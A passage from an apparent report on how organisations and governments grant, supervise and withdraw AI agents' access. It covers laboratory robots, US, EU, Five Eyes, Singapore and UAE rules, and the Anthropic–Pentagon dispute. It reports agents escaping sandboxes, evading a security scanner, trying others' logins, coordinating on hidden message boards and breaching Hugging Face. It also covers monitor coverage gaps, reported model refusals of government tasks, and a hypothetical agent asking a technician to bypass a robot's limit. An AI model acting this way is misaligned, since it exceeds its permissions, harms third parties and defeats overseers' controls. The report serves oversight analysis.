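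On 24 October, the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for deployment and driverless testing with immediate effect. It said the cars were not safe for public use and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Cruise could still test with a driver. Because the DMV gave both reasons, it is uncertain whether Cruise would have kept its permits if it had described the dragging clearly.

Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise hired to investigate, reported in January 2024 that Cruise's staff had tried to play the full video for regulators, but that connection problems had probably prevented some officials from seeing it clearly. The staff had not pointed out the dragging, though the firm did not find that the staff had set out to deceive anyone. A company can therefore lose a regulator's trust without telling an outright lie, if it doesn't point out the most important fact.

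The current rules make it easier for the DMV to demand information, but a company could still answer on time and leave something out. The same problem arises when an agent or its developer is the only source of information about an incident. A laboratory should record the robot's movements and camera footage in a system that the agent can't edit, and give investigators the original records along with any summary.

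The crash also shows why engineers have to design emergency behaviour carefully. Pulling over is usually safer than stopping in traffic, but here it made the woman's injuries worse. Cruise's cars had already driven millions of miles without a driver, but testers would probably have had to stage such an unusual situation to discover the problem.

### What carries over to general agents

A driverless car has a defined task: carrying people or goods along a road without hitting anything. The research agent might test coatings today and write a safety manual tomorrow. The company can't issue one permit for everything the agent does, but it can issue one for the robot, covering a fixed set of procedures, chemicals, volumes and temperatures. The permit would serve the same purpose as a car's operational design domain.

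California requires that self-driving cars be unable to drive themselves outside their approved conditions before the public can use them. A general agent is harder to confine this way because it can ask people to do what its equipment is built not to do. If a laboratory robot blocks an agent's command to heat a sample to 100°C, the agent could email a technician and ask him to do it by hand. The limit on the robot therefore protects people only if the technician also knows not to take such instructions from the agent.

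Regulators can also compare driverless cars with human drivers, because police and governments record crashes and estimate how far people drive. A company might know how many samples its technicians spoil, but it probably has too few serious accidents to calculate a useful accident rate for one kind of experiment. The chemist therefore can't judge whether the agent is safer than a person, so she has to decide how much risk is acceptable and use the machine's limits to keep the risk below that level.

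California's order of stages also suits laboratory agents, because a person can intervene while the evidence is weakest. The DMV's smaller restrictions are useful too. If an agent makes mistakes only with one solvent, the chemist can remove that solvent and let the other experiments continue.

### The two days on the robot

The chemist should approve the two days, as long as a technician is present whenever the robot runs. Engineers write the procedures for mixing, coating, curing and cooling. The agent chooses the ingredients and amounts from a fixed list but can't change the robot's code. Each sample uses at most 20 millilitres of resin, and the enclosure never holds more than 500 millilitres. A separate switch cuts the heater's power at 80°C.

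On the first morning, the robot runs the procedures with water. Engineers use the agent's account to make three requests that the software should reject: 21 millilitres of resin, an unlisted solvent and a curing temperature of 100°C. They also submit 26 orders of 20 millilitres, and the software should reject the last because it would take the total over the enclosure's limit. The engineers then open the door while the arm is moving, press the emergency stop and check that the heater's switch works even when the software sends the heater a command to continue.

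That afternoon, the robot makes 32 samples of coatings that the company has already tested. If the known bad coatings don't crack and the known good ones do, something is wrong with the procedure, and the agent shouldn't start on new mixtures. If the results match the company's earlier tests, the chemist approves up to 64 new samples for the second day. She reads the list of mixtures before the robot starts and examines the panels herself afterwards.

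The grant specifies the model version the company has tested. The grant ends early if the agent tries to reach the robot's controls directly or asks someone to carry out by hand an action the software has blocked. The technician takes instructions about the robot only from the chemist.

At $50 an hour, the technician's 16 hours cost $800, so the company may want the robot to run unattended next time. Even if the agent designs all 96 samples without a mistake, its error rate could still be as high as about 3% per sample. That rate is too high if an error could start a fire, but it might be acceptable if the engineers can show that the worst the robot can do is spoil a panel.

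## What governments require

Governments deal with AI agents as users, regulators and military commanders, and their requirements differ greatly between these roles. A US agency needs a signed risk assessment before it lets AI largely decide who gets a public loan, while most private companies can give an agent $2,000 or a laboratory robot without asking anyone.

### The Five Eyes guidance

On 1 May 2026, the cyber security agencies of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States released joint advice on AI agents (CISA, 2026). The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) tells organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and never to give them broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems. It says organisations should start with clearly defined tasks, widen an agent's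 access and autonomy in stages, and reduce both when the agent fails. They should also consider whether they could drop a repetitive task instead of automating it.

The agencies are cautious partly because they don't trust the available tests. Small changes in wording can alter a security evaluation's result, and evaluations only partly reproduce real conditions. The agencies think this makes it nearly impossible to validate an agent's security reliably. Until testing methods improve, they want organisations to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly, and to prioritise reversibility and containment over efficiency.

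In one of their scenarios, a company saves trouble by giving a purchasing agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews those permissions only once, when the agent starts work. An attacker later takes over a minor tool that the agent uses, and can then change contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because a trusted agent took every action. In another scenario, a malicious insider asks an agent to install a security patch and "clean up the firewall logs". The agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow it to.

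The agencies want a system's designers or operators, not the agent, to decide which actions need approval. Their examples include resetting a system, sending data out of the network and deleting critical records. For actions with moderate stakes, they suggest requiring several agents to agree, although agreement between copies of one model would be weak protection. When the stakes are high, they suggest also requiring a person's approval.

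The guidance is advisory and doesn't define "low-risk" precisely. The agencies acknowledge that agents already work in critical infrastructure and defence, so the guidance is stricter than current practice. The chief chemist's company would also depart from it. The research agent's test records contain trade secrets and the robot could injure someone, so neither request is both low-risk and non-sensitive. The company would follow the advice on narrow access but not the advice on which tasks to choose. In August, after an agent took an unapproved action, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) told individuals, too, to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks.

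### How a US agency approves AI

Before a US agency can use a new computer system, a senior official must authorise it under Circular A-130, a long-standing policy of the White House budget office. Staff grade the system by the harm that a breach could do, choose security controls to match, and have assessors test them. The official reads the results, including a list of weaknesses still to fix, and either accepts the remaining risk in writing or refuses. Staff monitor the system afterwards, and a major change can require a new decision.

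The Office of Management and Budget's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025) sets extra rules for "high-impact" AI. AI is high-impact when its output is a principal basis for decisions or actions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on matters such as people's rights, health, jobs or access to services. It can be high-impact whether or not a person oversees it.

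The budget office keeps the two approvals separate. The first mostly covers security, and the second covers how the agency uses the AI. A secure system might still deny housing loans to people who qualify. Since April 2026, agencies have had to follow seven practices for high-impact AI.

| Practice | What the agency must do |
|---|---|
| Testing | Test the AI before deployment in ways that reflect expected real-world results |
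| Impact assessment | Record the purpose, data, likely effects and costs; obtain an independent review; have an official sign for the risk |
| Monitoring | Look for harm, security problems and changes in the system or its use |
| Training | Teach operators to interpret the output and act on it |
| Human oversight | Provide suitable supervision and, where practicable, a fail-safe |
| Appeals | Offer affected people a timely review by a person, when appropriate |
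| Feedback | Let users and the public comment, where appropriate |

An agency must safely stop any high-impact use of AI that doesn't meet these requirements. The Trump administration kept the broad outline of the Biden administration's rules. *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (Friedler and Selbst, 2026) traces both versions to the same decade of work by campaigners, companies and academics.

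The signature is probably the most useful part, because it makes a named official responsible for a particular use. The evidence behind it may be weak. The budget office sets no pass mark for the tests, so one agency could accept an error rate of 5% and another only 0.1%. The independent reviewer must have had no part in developing the AI, but works for the same agency. An agency that can't inspect a vendor's model may test it by sending it questions and observing the answers.

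An agency's chief AI officer can also waive a practice by finding in writing that following it would increase overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer must report the waiver to the budget office within 30 days and recertify it each year. Pilot projects are exempt if they are small and short, the chief AI officer approves them, people can opt in or out where possible, and the agency follows the seven practices where practicable. The rules don't specify a maximum size or length for a pilot.

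A federal laboratory could probably use the research agent to investigate the cracked coating without following the seven practices, because the budget office's memo doesn't cover AI that carries out basic or applied research. For other uses, the office presumes that AI is high-impact if it is a principal basis for moving robots that could seriously injure people, or for handling hazardous chemicals. That presumption would apply if a maintenance depot used the same robot to mix coatings for its vehicles, though the danger to the technician would be the same in both places.

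Whether an AI use counts as high-impact depends largely on whether the AI's output is the "principal basis" for a decision. The budget office presumes that hiring uses are high-impact, but in August 2026 the federal personnel office said that AI that supports the evaluation of applicants probably falls outside the category, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026). That makes sense if recruiters weigh the AI's output against other evidence. But if they accept its ranking almost every time, the ranking determines the decision in practice. An agency can find this out only by counting how often recruiters disagree with the ranking.

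Individual departments add their own rules. The Department of Homeland Security bars its staff from relying solely on AI for arrests, searches or denials of benefits. MeriTalk's *Policy Change Lets DHS CAIO Waive AI Limits* reports that a revision in September lets the department's chief AI officer waive any requirement of its AI directive, including its bans on particular uses, if the exception is consistent with law and government-wide policy. The officer must document the reasons. Waivers let the department respond to cases its rules didn't foresee, but they also allow one official to approve a prohibited use.

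The government also asks sellers for evidence. Under rules from December 2025, contracts for language models must require truthful and politically neutral answers. A company reselling another firm's model may have to disclose the filters and hidden instructions it has added, according to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon issues AI contract templates for unbiased LLM rules* (2026). These disclosures would help an agency predict when a model will refuse a task, but they provide little evidence of whether an agent will stay within its permissions.

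### The authority ladder

The budget office classifies AI by the decisions it affects. An agent with an administrator's password to an office file server might make no decisions about anyone's rights, but it could delete years of work. In the FedScoop opinion article *Federal AI needs an authority ladder before agents get the keys*, the consultant Gleb Tsipursky proposes classifying AI by what it can reach and change.

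| Step | What the AI may do | What the agency should require |
|---|---|---|
| Advisory | Read approved information and propose outputs, while a person remains responsible for acting | Ordinary checks on privacy, data and accuracy |
| Bounded | Take reversible actions in a tightly limited environment | Short-lived credentials, least privilege, full logs and approval before it enters higher-impact systems |
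| Consequential | Run code in working systems, contact outsiders without review, change important records or make decisions with serious effects | Independent tests, strong isolation, constant monitoring, fast withdrawal of credentials and a rehearsed response to incidents |

Under Tsipursky's proposal, every agent would come with an "authority statement" listing its credentials, network reach, data access, rights to run code, ability to contact outsiders, and the actions it may take without approval. Officials would have to approve any increase in this authority. In support, he cites the July attack on Hugging Face, in which an agent took roughly 17,600 actions over several days. Many failed, but the agent kept trying until it found a combination that worked.

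Under the ladder, agencies would ask for more evidence as an agent gains power, and a contracting officer could apply it without understanding how the model works. However, an agent that only reads files would usually sit on the lowest step, although it could do irreversible harm if it could also send what it read outside the agency. The authority statement covers an agent's scope in detail but omits the grant's purpose and end date and who supervises the agent. No agency appears to have tried the ladder yet. Tsipursky earns his living by helping organisations adopt AI.

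### Whether a person must always be involved

Officials disagree about how much supervision they can provide. At a conference in Washington on 21 October 2026, Ajay Phogat, an adviser at Customs and Border Protection, said that a human "has always to be in the loop". MeriTalk (2026) reports that Rudolf Rojas, a security lead at the Department of Agriculture, doubted that agencies could keep a human involved at every step with fewer staff and limited contractor help. He would rather let agents do the work and report back, while the agency restricts their privileges and monitors its networks continuously.

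Rojas said he would not want to give an agent his own privileges, so he was not arguing for powerful agents. Phogat's position is stricter than the policy of his agency's parent department, Homeland Security, which since September has required human oversight only for high-impact uses.

Arithmetic supports Rojas if "in the loop" means approving every action. Suppose an agency's agents take 10,000 actions a day and each approval takes 30 seconds. Reviewing them all would take about 83 hours, a full day's work for more than ten people. If only one action in 100 needed approval, one person could review those actions in 50 minutes.

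Phogat's argument is stronger for actions that people can't easily undo. If a border agency wrongly detains a traveller overnight, finding the mistake in a log the next morning doesn't undo the detention. The two officials could probably agree that a person should decide whether to take such actions and software should monitor the rest. That rule would still need a list of the actions that require a person's decision, and neither official proposed one.

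Felipe Fernandez of Fortinet Federal, a security company, recommended controls outside the model, such as a gateway that checks its inputs and outputs, and a way for staff to stop an agent. Both would work under either official's approach.

### Singapore and the United Arab Emirates

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published a voluntary framework for agents in January 2026. It asks organisations to assess and limit the risks before deployment, make people meaningfully accountable, apply technical controls throughout an agent's life, and help users act responsibly. In practice, an organisation would choose suitable tasks, restrict an agent's tools and data, and decide when a person must approve an action. The framework also warns about automation bias, the tendency to trust a system because it has usually been right.

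The United Arab Emirates focuses on monitoring agents while they work. McMullen writes in *AI agents enter government, putting identity and accountability to the test* that every federal AI agent must connect to a "control tower", which logs its actions and reasoning so that AI and people can audit them continuously. The government wants to move half of its federal services and operations to AI within two years. McMullen runs a company that sells controls for agents, so she has a commercial interest in such requirements.

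Singapore's scheme would record why an organisation thought an agent suitable and who answers for it, while the Emirates' would record what the agent did. A central log lets auditors find a fault that affects several ministries, and a ministry that ran an agent outside it would be breaking the rule. But a log doesn't stop a bad payment, and a model's written reasoning may not reveal why it acted. A single store of every agent's activity would also attract spies.

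McMullen would go beyond logging by tying each agent to an accountable person or institution, giving it a limited mandate that officials can cancel everywhere at once, and letting auditors verify its records without relying on the vendor. Australia's government had to rely on OpenAI to learn that an agent had entered a government system. The US National Archives and Records Administration takes a narrower view of what agencies must preserve. Its *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials* states that using an AI platform does not by itself create a federal record. Whether material counts as a record depends on factors such as whether the agency relies on it for a decision. The guidance covers only records law, so an agency may still have to keep logs for security.

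### Human oversight under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act applies to companies as well as public bodies. Its strictest rules for permitted systems apply to "high-risk" uses, which include hiring, credit scoring, education, policing and some safety parts of machines. Before selling such a system, its provider must assess the risks, write technical documentation, build in logging and show that the system meets the Act's requirements. For many uses, the provider checks this itself, but some systems, including certain kinds of biometric identification, may need an outside assessor.

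Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. These people must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for automation bias, interpret the output, disregard it and stop the system. The organisation that uses the system must assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it.

The Act doesn't generally require a person to approve each action, so an agent at level 4 could comply if its supervisor could intervene in time. It is easier for a provider to supply a stop button than to show that the supervisor would use it in time. A provider could test its supervisors by planting known errors and counting how many they catch, as Anthropic did when it tested people with approval prompts.

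These duties were due to start in August 2026, but the EU postponed them in July. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety laws. The research agent's order for gloves would not be high-risk, but the company would come under these rules if it used the agent to rank job applicants.

### Frontier laws and the White House accord

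California and New York regulate the companies that develop the most powerful models. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. Its main requirements apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. Each developer must publish a framework explaining how it assesses and limits catastrophic risks, and must follow that framework. When a developer releases a new model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments and disclose how much outside evaluators were involved.

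The law also requires the framework to address risks from use inside the company, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. The developer must send the state's emergency services office a summary of its internal-use assessments every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it has agreed. It must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people face an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

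New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Lawmakers amended it to follow California's law closely, including on internal use, but developers will have 72 hours to report an incident. Neither law requires an independent audit.

In both states, the law requires a developer to keep its promises but lets the developer decide what to promise. Vague thresholds may be easier to comply with than precise ones. California can fine a developer up to $1 million per violation, at most 0.2% of annual revenue for the companies with the main duties.

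The White House accord of 29 September 2026 has no such force. President Trump signed it with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The Associated Press reported that the companies agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord uses the term "Super Intelligence". According to National Law Review's *The White House Adopts "Super Intelligence" Terminology and Launches SI-Powered America.gov* (2026), US agencies must now use that term instead of "artificial intelligence" in most official communications.

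| Rule | Who must act | Evidence | Independent check | Force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Mainly providers | Risk assessment, technical documents, logs | For some systems | Law; duties start in December 2027 and August 2028 |
| California | Large frontier developers | Published framework, report on each new model, summaries on internal use | Not required, but the developer must disclose outsiders' role | Law since January 2026 |
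| New York | Large frontier developers | Similar to California | Not required | Law from January 2027 |
| White House accord | Six companies | Internal controls and an outside audit | Promised | Voluntary |

The accord goes further on audits than either state law, but a company that dismissed its auditor would face embarrassment at most. In California, a company that ignored its published framework could be taken to court. A state could require the audit by law and specify what the auditor may see.

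None of these rules would require the chemist to prove anything before she gave the research agent its four resources. The state laws apply to the developer of the agent's model, and ordinary laws on workplace safety, contracts and confidential data apply to her company.

### Reviews and tests for autonomous weapons

The White House budget office's rules don't cover national security systems. For weapons, its memo refers agencies to Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy. The January 2023 version defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. It requires that the design of these weapons let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it doesn't ban the weapons or require a person to approve every attack.

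A new autonomous weapon normally passes through five stages:

1. **Review before development.** The under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering, together with the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, must approve the project. They consider whether the design allows enough human judgement and whether the weapon can stay within the time and area its commander intends. If it can't, it should stop or ask an operator.
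2. **Legal review.** Lawyers examine whether the weapon would comply with the law of war, first in a preliminary review and again before its use.
3. **Testing.** Engineers check the hardware and software, then test the weapon in realistic conditions against opponents who adapt and try to defeat it.
4. **Review before fielding.** Senior officials decide again, this time with test results. The under secretary for acquisition and sustainment takes the place of the one for research and engineering. They also consider training, and whether operators can understand the controls and switch the weapon off.
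5. **Testing after changes.** Engineers test the software again when it changes, because an update could introduce new faults.

Some weapons are exempt from the senior reviews, including human-supervised defences that protect a crewed ship or base from attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle. The deputy secretary of defence can also waive the reviews in cases of urgent military need.

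This is staged access, with one decision before the Pentagon builds a weapon and another before it uses one. The directive requires more realistic tests than the budget office does, but it doesn't set a maximum rate of unintended attacks. Testing couldn't establish a very low rate, and a real opponent may do something that no tester tried.

A general model such as Claude could influence an attack without triggering the senior reviews. If it suggested targets and an officer approved them, the weapon would not have selected the targets on its own, even if the officer approved every suggestion. The directive draws the same line as the budget office's "principal basis" test and has the same weakness when people approve suggestions by habit.

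### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The Pentagon began using Claude in March 2025 under a special usage policy, and six months later it insisted that the model be available for "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop every restriction except those on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. This account comes from Anthropic's own court filing, as summarised in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. In February 2026, Anthropic refused a request from the secretary of war, Pete Hegseth, to remove the remaining limits, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* (2026).

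On 4 March, Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws. The designations let the Pentagon keep Claude out of its contractors' work as well as its own. Anthropic challenged them in separate courts.

| | Title 10, section 3252 | Title 41, section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Court | Federal district court in Northern California | Federal appeals court in Washington |
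| Decision | 27 August 2026: designation unlawful | 25 September 2026: designation upheld, two votes to one |
| Position in late November | A permanent injunction blocks it | In force while Anthropic seeks a rehearing |

The Pentagon argues that it can't depend on a supplier that limits how the military fights. Emil Michael, its under secretary for research and engineering, told CNBC on 20 November that Anthropic's terms rule out battlefield management and weapons development, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Since the department's suppliers develop weapons, he said, a model they can't use for that work is a risk to the supply chain. The limits he described are much broader than the two in Anthropic's filing, and both sides have an interest in how broad the limits appear.

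The government dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the government's version of Claude after deployment. The appeals court still found it sufficient that Anthropic trains the model and could in theory send updates, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The court also cited occasions when Claude had reportedly refused government tasks, though Anthropic later resolved those problems. A refusal in the middle of an operation could lead to deaths, so the military has good reason to want to know in advance what a model will do. That is a reason to test any supplier's model and keep an alternative ready.

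Anthropic replies that Congress wrote the law to stop hostile foreign actors, and that the ruling would let the Pentagon use it against any government contractor. It says that Hegseth skipped the required notice and punished the company for its public statements about AI safety. The appeals court's majority accepted that the department had not followed the procedure but considered the error harmless. It read "manipulate" to include controlling how a product operates, so Anthropic's motives didn't matter. It also found that the department made the designation because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of its public advocacy, as Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) explains.

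The California judge, Rita Lin, had reached the opposite conclusion on retaliation from the same facts. She found that the Pentagon wanted to make a public example of Anthropic, in breach of the company's right to free speech. Kelley (2026), in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*, reports that she called the designation "unlawful retaliation". Popular AI (2026), in *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*, reports that her order still left the Pentagon free to stop buying Claude and choose another provider.

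The legal questions rest on a disagreement about who may limit the scope of a grant. The argument for the Pentagon is that voters can remove a government whose military policy they dislike but have no such power over a company, and that a private rule could change whenever the company's management changed. The argument for Anthropic is that a promise to allow only lawful uses gives no protection beyond the law itself. Directive 3000.09 permits autonomous weapons after review, but the Pentagon can waive the senior reviews or rewrite the directive, and Anthropic's limit would still apply if it did. A developer may also know better than its customer when a model is too unreliable for a task, although neither court had to decide whether Claude could safely control a weapon.

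CNBC reported that the military used Claude to support operations in the Iran war even after the talks had collapsed. Anthropic can argue this shows that Claude was not an urgent danger, and the Pentagon can reply that it shows how exposed the military would be if a supplier it relied on refused.

Contractors must remove Claude when a Pentagon contracting officer directs them to in writing, Mondaq reports. The ruling doesn't automatically require them to do so. Anthropic says its exclusion has cost it billions of dollars in business, a figure no court has confirmed.

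On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no legal question of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). As of 20 November, the court had not announced a decision. Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*) expects the court to grant the request, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

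## How access is withdrawn and restored

Suppose the research agent has been working for four days when the database denies it access to a customer file. The agent tries again with a login that an engineer left in an old script. The second attempt also fails, and no data leaks. The chief chemist still has to decide whether to stop the agent, how much of its access to remove, and what would persuade her to restore it.

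### The parts of a withdrawal

It is easier to make these decisions before anything goes wrong. The table sets out a withdrawal plan for the research agent.

| Part | What it settles | The research agent |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The events that start a withdrawal | Any attempt to get around a refusal |
| Authority | Who may stop the agent, and who may restart it | The chemist, the technician or an engineer may stop it; restarting takes both the chemist and an engineer |
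| Speed | How soon access ends | The database and the card block it at once; the robot goes to its safe stop |
| Coverage | One session, one resource or everything | All four resources |
| Notice | Who must know | The login's owner, the purchasing clerk, and the supplier if any orders are open |
| Reopening | The evidence that restores access | A known cause, a repair and clean tests |

A developer can restrict a model for reasons other than misconduct. OpenAI tightened its controls on Astra in August 2026 because of the model's possible hacking ability, although Astra had played no part in the attack on Hugging Face the month before. A developer can also withhold access before anyone depends on it, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra.

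More people should be able to stop an agent than to restart it, because an unnecessary stop usually delays work by a few hours, while a mistaken restart can repeat the accident. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI promised clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it.

Cancelling the research agent's grant would stop its tokens from renewing, but the last token could keep working for up to an hour. In an emergency, the database should reject the agent's account directly. Engineers also have to cancel its queued jobs and any orders it has not yet sent.

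How much access to withdraw depends on whether the failure suggests that the agent could fail the same way in its other work. If a chemist's agent orders the wrong gloves, she can block its purchasing card and let its simulations continue. But if the agent tries someone else's login to open a file, it might also try a clerk's password to buy a solvent, so she stops all of its work.

### OpenAI's long-running model

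The best-documented case of a company withdrawing an agent's access and later restoring it is OpenAI's internal use of a model built to work alone for very long periods. Earlier models usually gave up when they met a barrier and returned to the user, but this one often kept trying. On one task, it spent about an hour finding a way out of its sandbox, then posted test results publicly against instructions. On another, it tried to obtain other systems' private solutions. When a security scanner blocked it, it got around the scanner, telling the user what it was doing.

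Stopping an agent doesn't take back what it has already released. OpenAI quickly closed the public post, but other people working on the same benchmark had already copied the method.

OpenAI's earlier tests had missed these failures, so it paused internal access and used the failures to write new tests. It also found that its models became worse at remembering instructions during long runs, and trained the model to remember them better. Users got a clearer view of what the model was doing.

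The main new safeguard was a monitor that reads the whole session, because harm can build up over several permitted steps. For example, an agent might save a coating's recipe in a shared folder and later open the folder to an outside supplier who needs to read a delivery note. Each step might look acceptable on its own, but together they give away the recipe. OpenAI's monitor can pause a session and alert the user, who decides whether the work should continue. However, the user wants the task finished and may approve out of habit.

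Before restoring limited access, OpenAI replayed a small set of past situations in which the model had misbehaved, this time with the new safeguards on. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misconduct, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. On 20 July, several weeks after restoring access, OpenAI said it had seen no serious attempt to get around the safeguards since.

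### How strong the evidence was

OpenAI did not publish how many cases it replayed or what share it caught. If the safeguards had caught all of 20 serious cases, they could still miss up to 14% of similar ones, at 95% confidence. The model also did not always repeat its misconduct, and a replay in which it behaves well does not test the monitor. If it misbehaved in only ten of the 20 and the safeguards caught all ten, that upper limit would rise to 26%.

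OpenAI had also used these failures to design the safeguards, so catching them again is weak evidence that the monitor would recognise a new kind of misconduct. OpenAI would have done better to keep some of the failures from the engineers and use those for the final test. Apollo's test of Anthropic's classifier included attacks that Anthropic never saw.

The severity ratings are also debatable. In one missed case, the model issued a command that would have ended every process it had permission to end on its machine, but the command timed out. In another, it explored other machines without a good reason and tried and failed to enter some belonging to OpenAI employees. Neither caused serious damage, but both are evidence of what the model might do with more access. A reviewer could rate each case by what would have happened if the attempt had worked.

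OpenAI wanted to use the model, and it also chose the cases, rated the misses and decided that the results were good enough. The clean record after reopening also depends on how much of the model's activity OpenAI could see. METR and Redwood Research examined the monitoring system as it stood in July. They estimated that it could cover only 75% to 94% of internal agent traffic from models at least as powerful as GPT-5.5, according to CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system*. OpenAI could have missed some misconduct in the rest.

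This evidence was reasonable support for OpenAI's next step, giving its own staff limited access and continuing to watch, but would have been poor support for a public release.

### The Hugging Face incident

On the day OpenAI published its account of the long-running model, its investigators linked its agents to an attack on Hugging Face. The attack began in cybersecurity evaluations, which OpenAI's monitoring of staff use did not cover. OpenAI's published timeline shows several chances to stop the attack.

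| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent in training leaves a note for other agents in a shared software store |
| Late May | An OpenAI team notices the messages and some forbidden internet access |
| 5 July | Security staff open an incident after heavy agent activity causes an outage |
| 8 July | OpenAI has rebuilt the store; agents regain internet access and start a new message board |
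| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing who is behind it |
| 19 July | An OpenAI security alert leads staff to start stopping the evaluations |
| 20–21 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack, tells Hugging Face and announces its involvement |

OpenAI withdrew access twice. In early July, its staff removed exposed credentials, rebuilt the store and let the evaluations resume. The people leading the repair did not know the significance of what their colleagues had seen in May, so they fixed the store without dealing with the agents' conduct. The agents were back on the internet by the day OpenAI finished rebuilding the store.

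The later investigation into the causes found that, before the incident, no OpenAI model had ever correctly answered 198 of the evaluation's 898 tasks. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The agents rarely gave up on a task that seemed impossible, and some looked for answers in other people's systems. OpenAI is now training its models to stop or ask for help when a task is broken.

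The evaluations also lacked protections that customers' agents have. In a later test, the instructions and controls of the ordinary ChatGPT product reduced the tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold. OpenAI estimates that its monitoring system, as it stood in late August, would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face. OpenAI had improved its monitors for the investigation using what it learned from the attack, so this estimate may overstate how well they work.

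This time OpenAI imposed much broader restrictions. It isolated the weights of the model mainly responsible, and it stopped frontier models in its research clusters from running code or using tools that could access the internet. It soon provided a more limited way to run code, and staff then reviewed each workload separately before letting it resume. Safety research moved to the more secure systems first.

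OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach* notes that other work continued, so the pause was narrower than the word suggests. The company's largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the run restarted once new safety and security requirements were in place, while some smaller experimental runs remained on hold. OpenAI had said it would first use smaller runs to gather evidence of the model's alignment. The announcement identifies the rules OpenAI adopted but includes no results from those runs, so outsiders can't judge how well the model did.

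### The 30-minute rule

OpenAI expects its staff to pause an activity if they can't rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes of a highest-priority alert. These alerts signal a likely violation of a critical security boundary and go to the safety, security and research teams.

The rule sets in advance what happens when nobody is sure whether something is wrong. Suppose an alert takes two hours to investigate. Without the rule, the agent might keep working all that time because nobody has proved that anything is wrong. Under the rule, the agent stops after 30 minutes and stays stopped while investigators use the remaining 90 minutes to finish. Similarly, adjudicators for security clearances must resolve doubt in favour of national security.

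The 30 minutes start only when staff receive the alert, so the rule would not have helped in May, when a team saw worrying behaviour but word of it did not reach the right people. The rule also puts pressure on staff to declare a false alarm before an expensive run stops. OpenAI could check for this by having someone outside the research team review a sample of the alerts that staff cleared.

Fortune (2026) describes the pause as automatic, but OpenAI's own account describes staff ordering it. Thirty minutes is a long time for software that can send many commands a minute, and OpenAI eventually wants severe alerts to shut an agent down without waiting for a person. The monitoring it sells with Astra already stops some tasks automatically. Users of ChatGPT or the coding tool Codex may be asked to review the action before the task continues, but a task that another company's software runs through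 OpenAI's programming interface stops without this review. A company that uses Astra to control a machine must therefore make sure the machine can stop safely without it.

### The pause after 20 September

The stricter controls did not prevent another escape. On 20 September, a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. OpenAI contained the model and paused both training and internal use of its most capable models. The pause lasted 11 days and ended on 1 October, but OpenAI did not announce the restart until 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

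OpenAI offered more evidence for this restart than for the one in August. It moved training and testing into offline environments and told teams of its own agents to try to break out. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying that the agents found unknown software flaws and faulty settings. These let the agents leave their sandboxes, move between systems, reach the live internet and communicate when they should have been isolated. OpenAI then made repairs, tightened its network and improved its ability to shut agents down.

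This was a much harder test than replaying old failures, because the agents were looking for routes that nobody had planned. Successful attacks show that the testers could find serious flaws, but they also make it more likely that other flaws remain. The strongest evidence would be another round of attacks after the repairs, made with the same effort, that produced no escapes.

OpenAI said it found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. A persistent agent might still find a difficult one, and the model in the earlier sandbox escape had kept trying for an hour. METR and Redwood had also not verified OpenAI's fixes for the flaws they found in its monitoring. Cutting off the internet is the more reassuring change, since engineers can test a network block without predicting how the model will behave.

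### Anthropic's narrower pause

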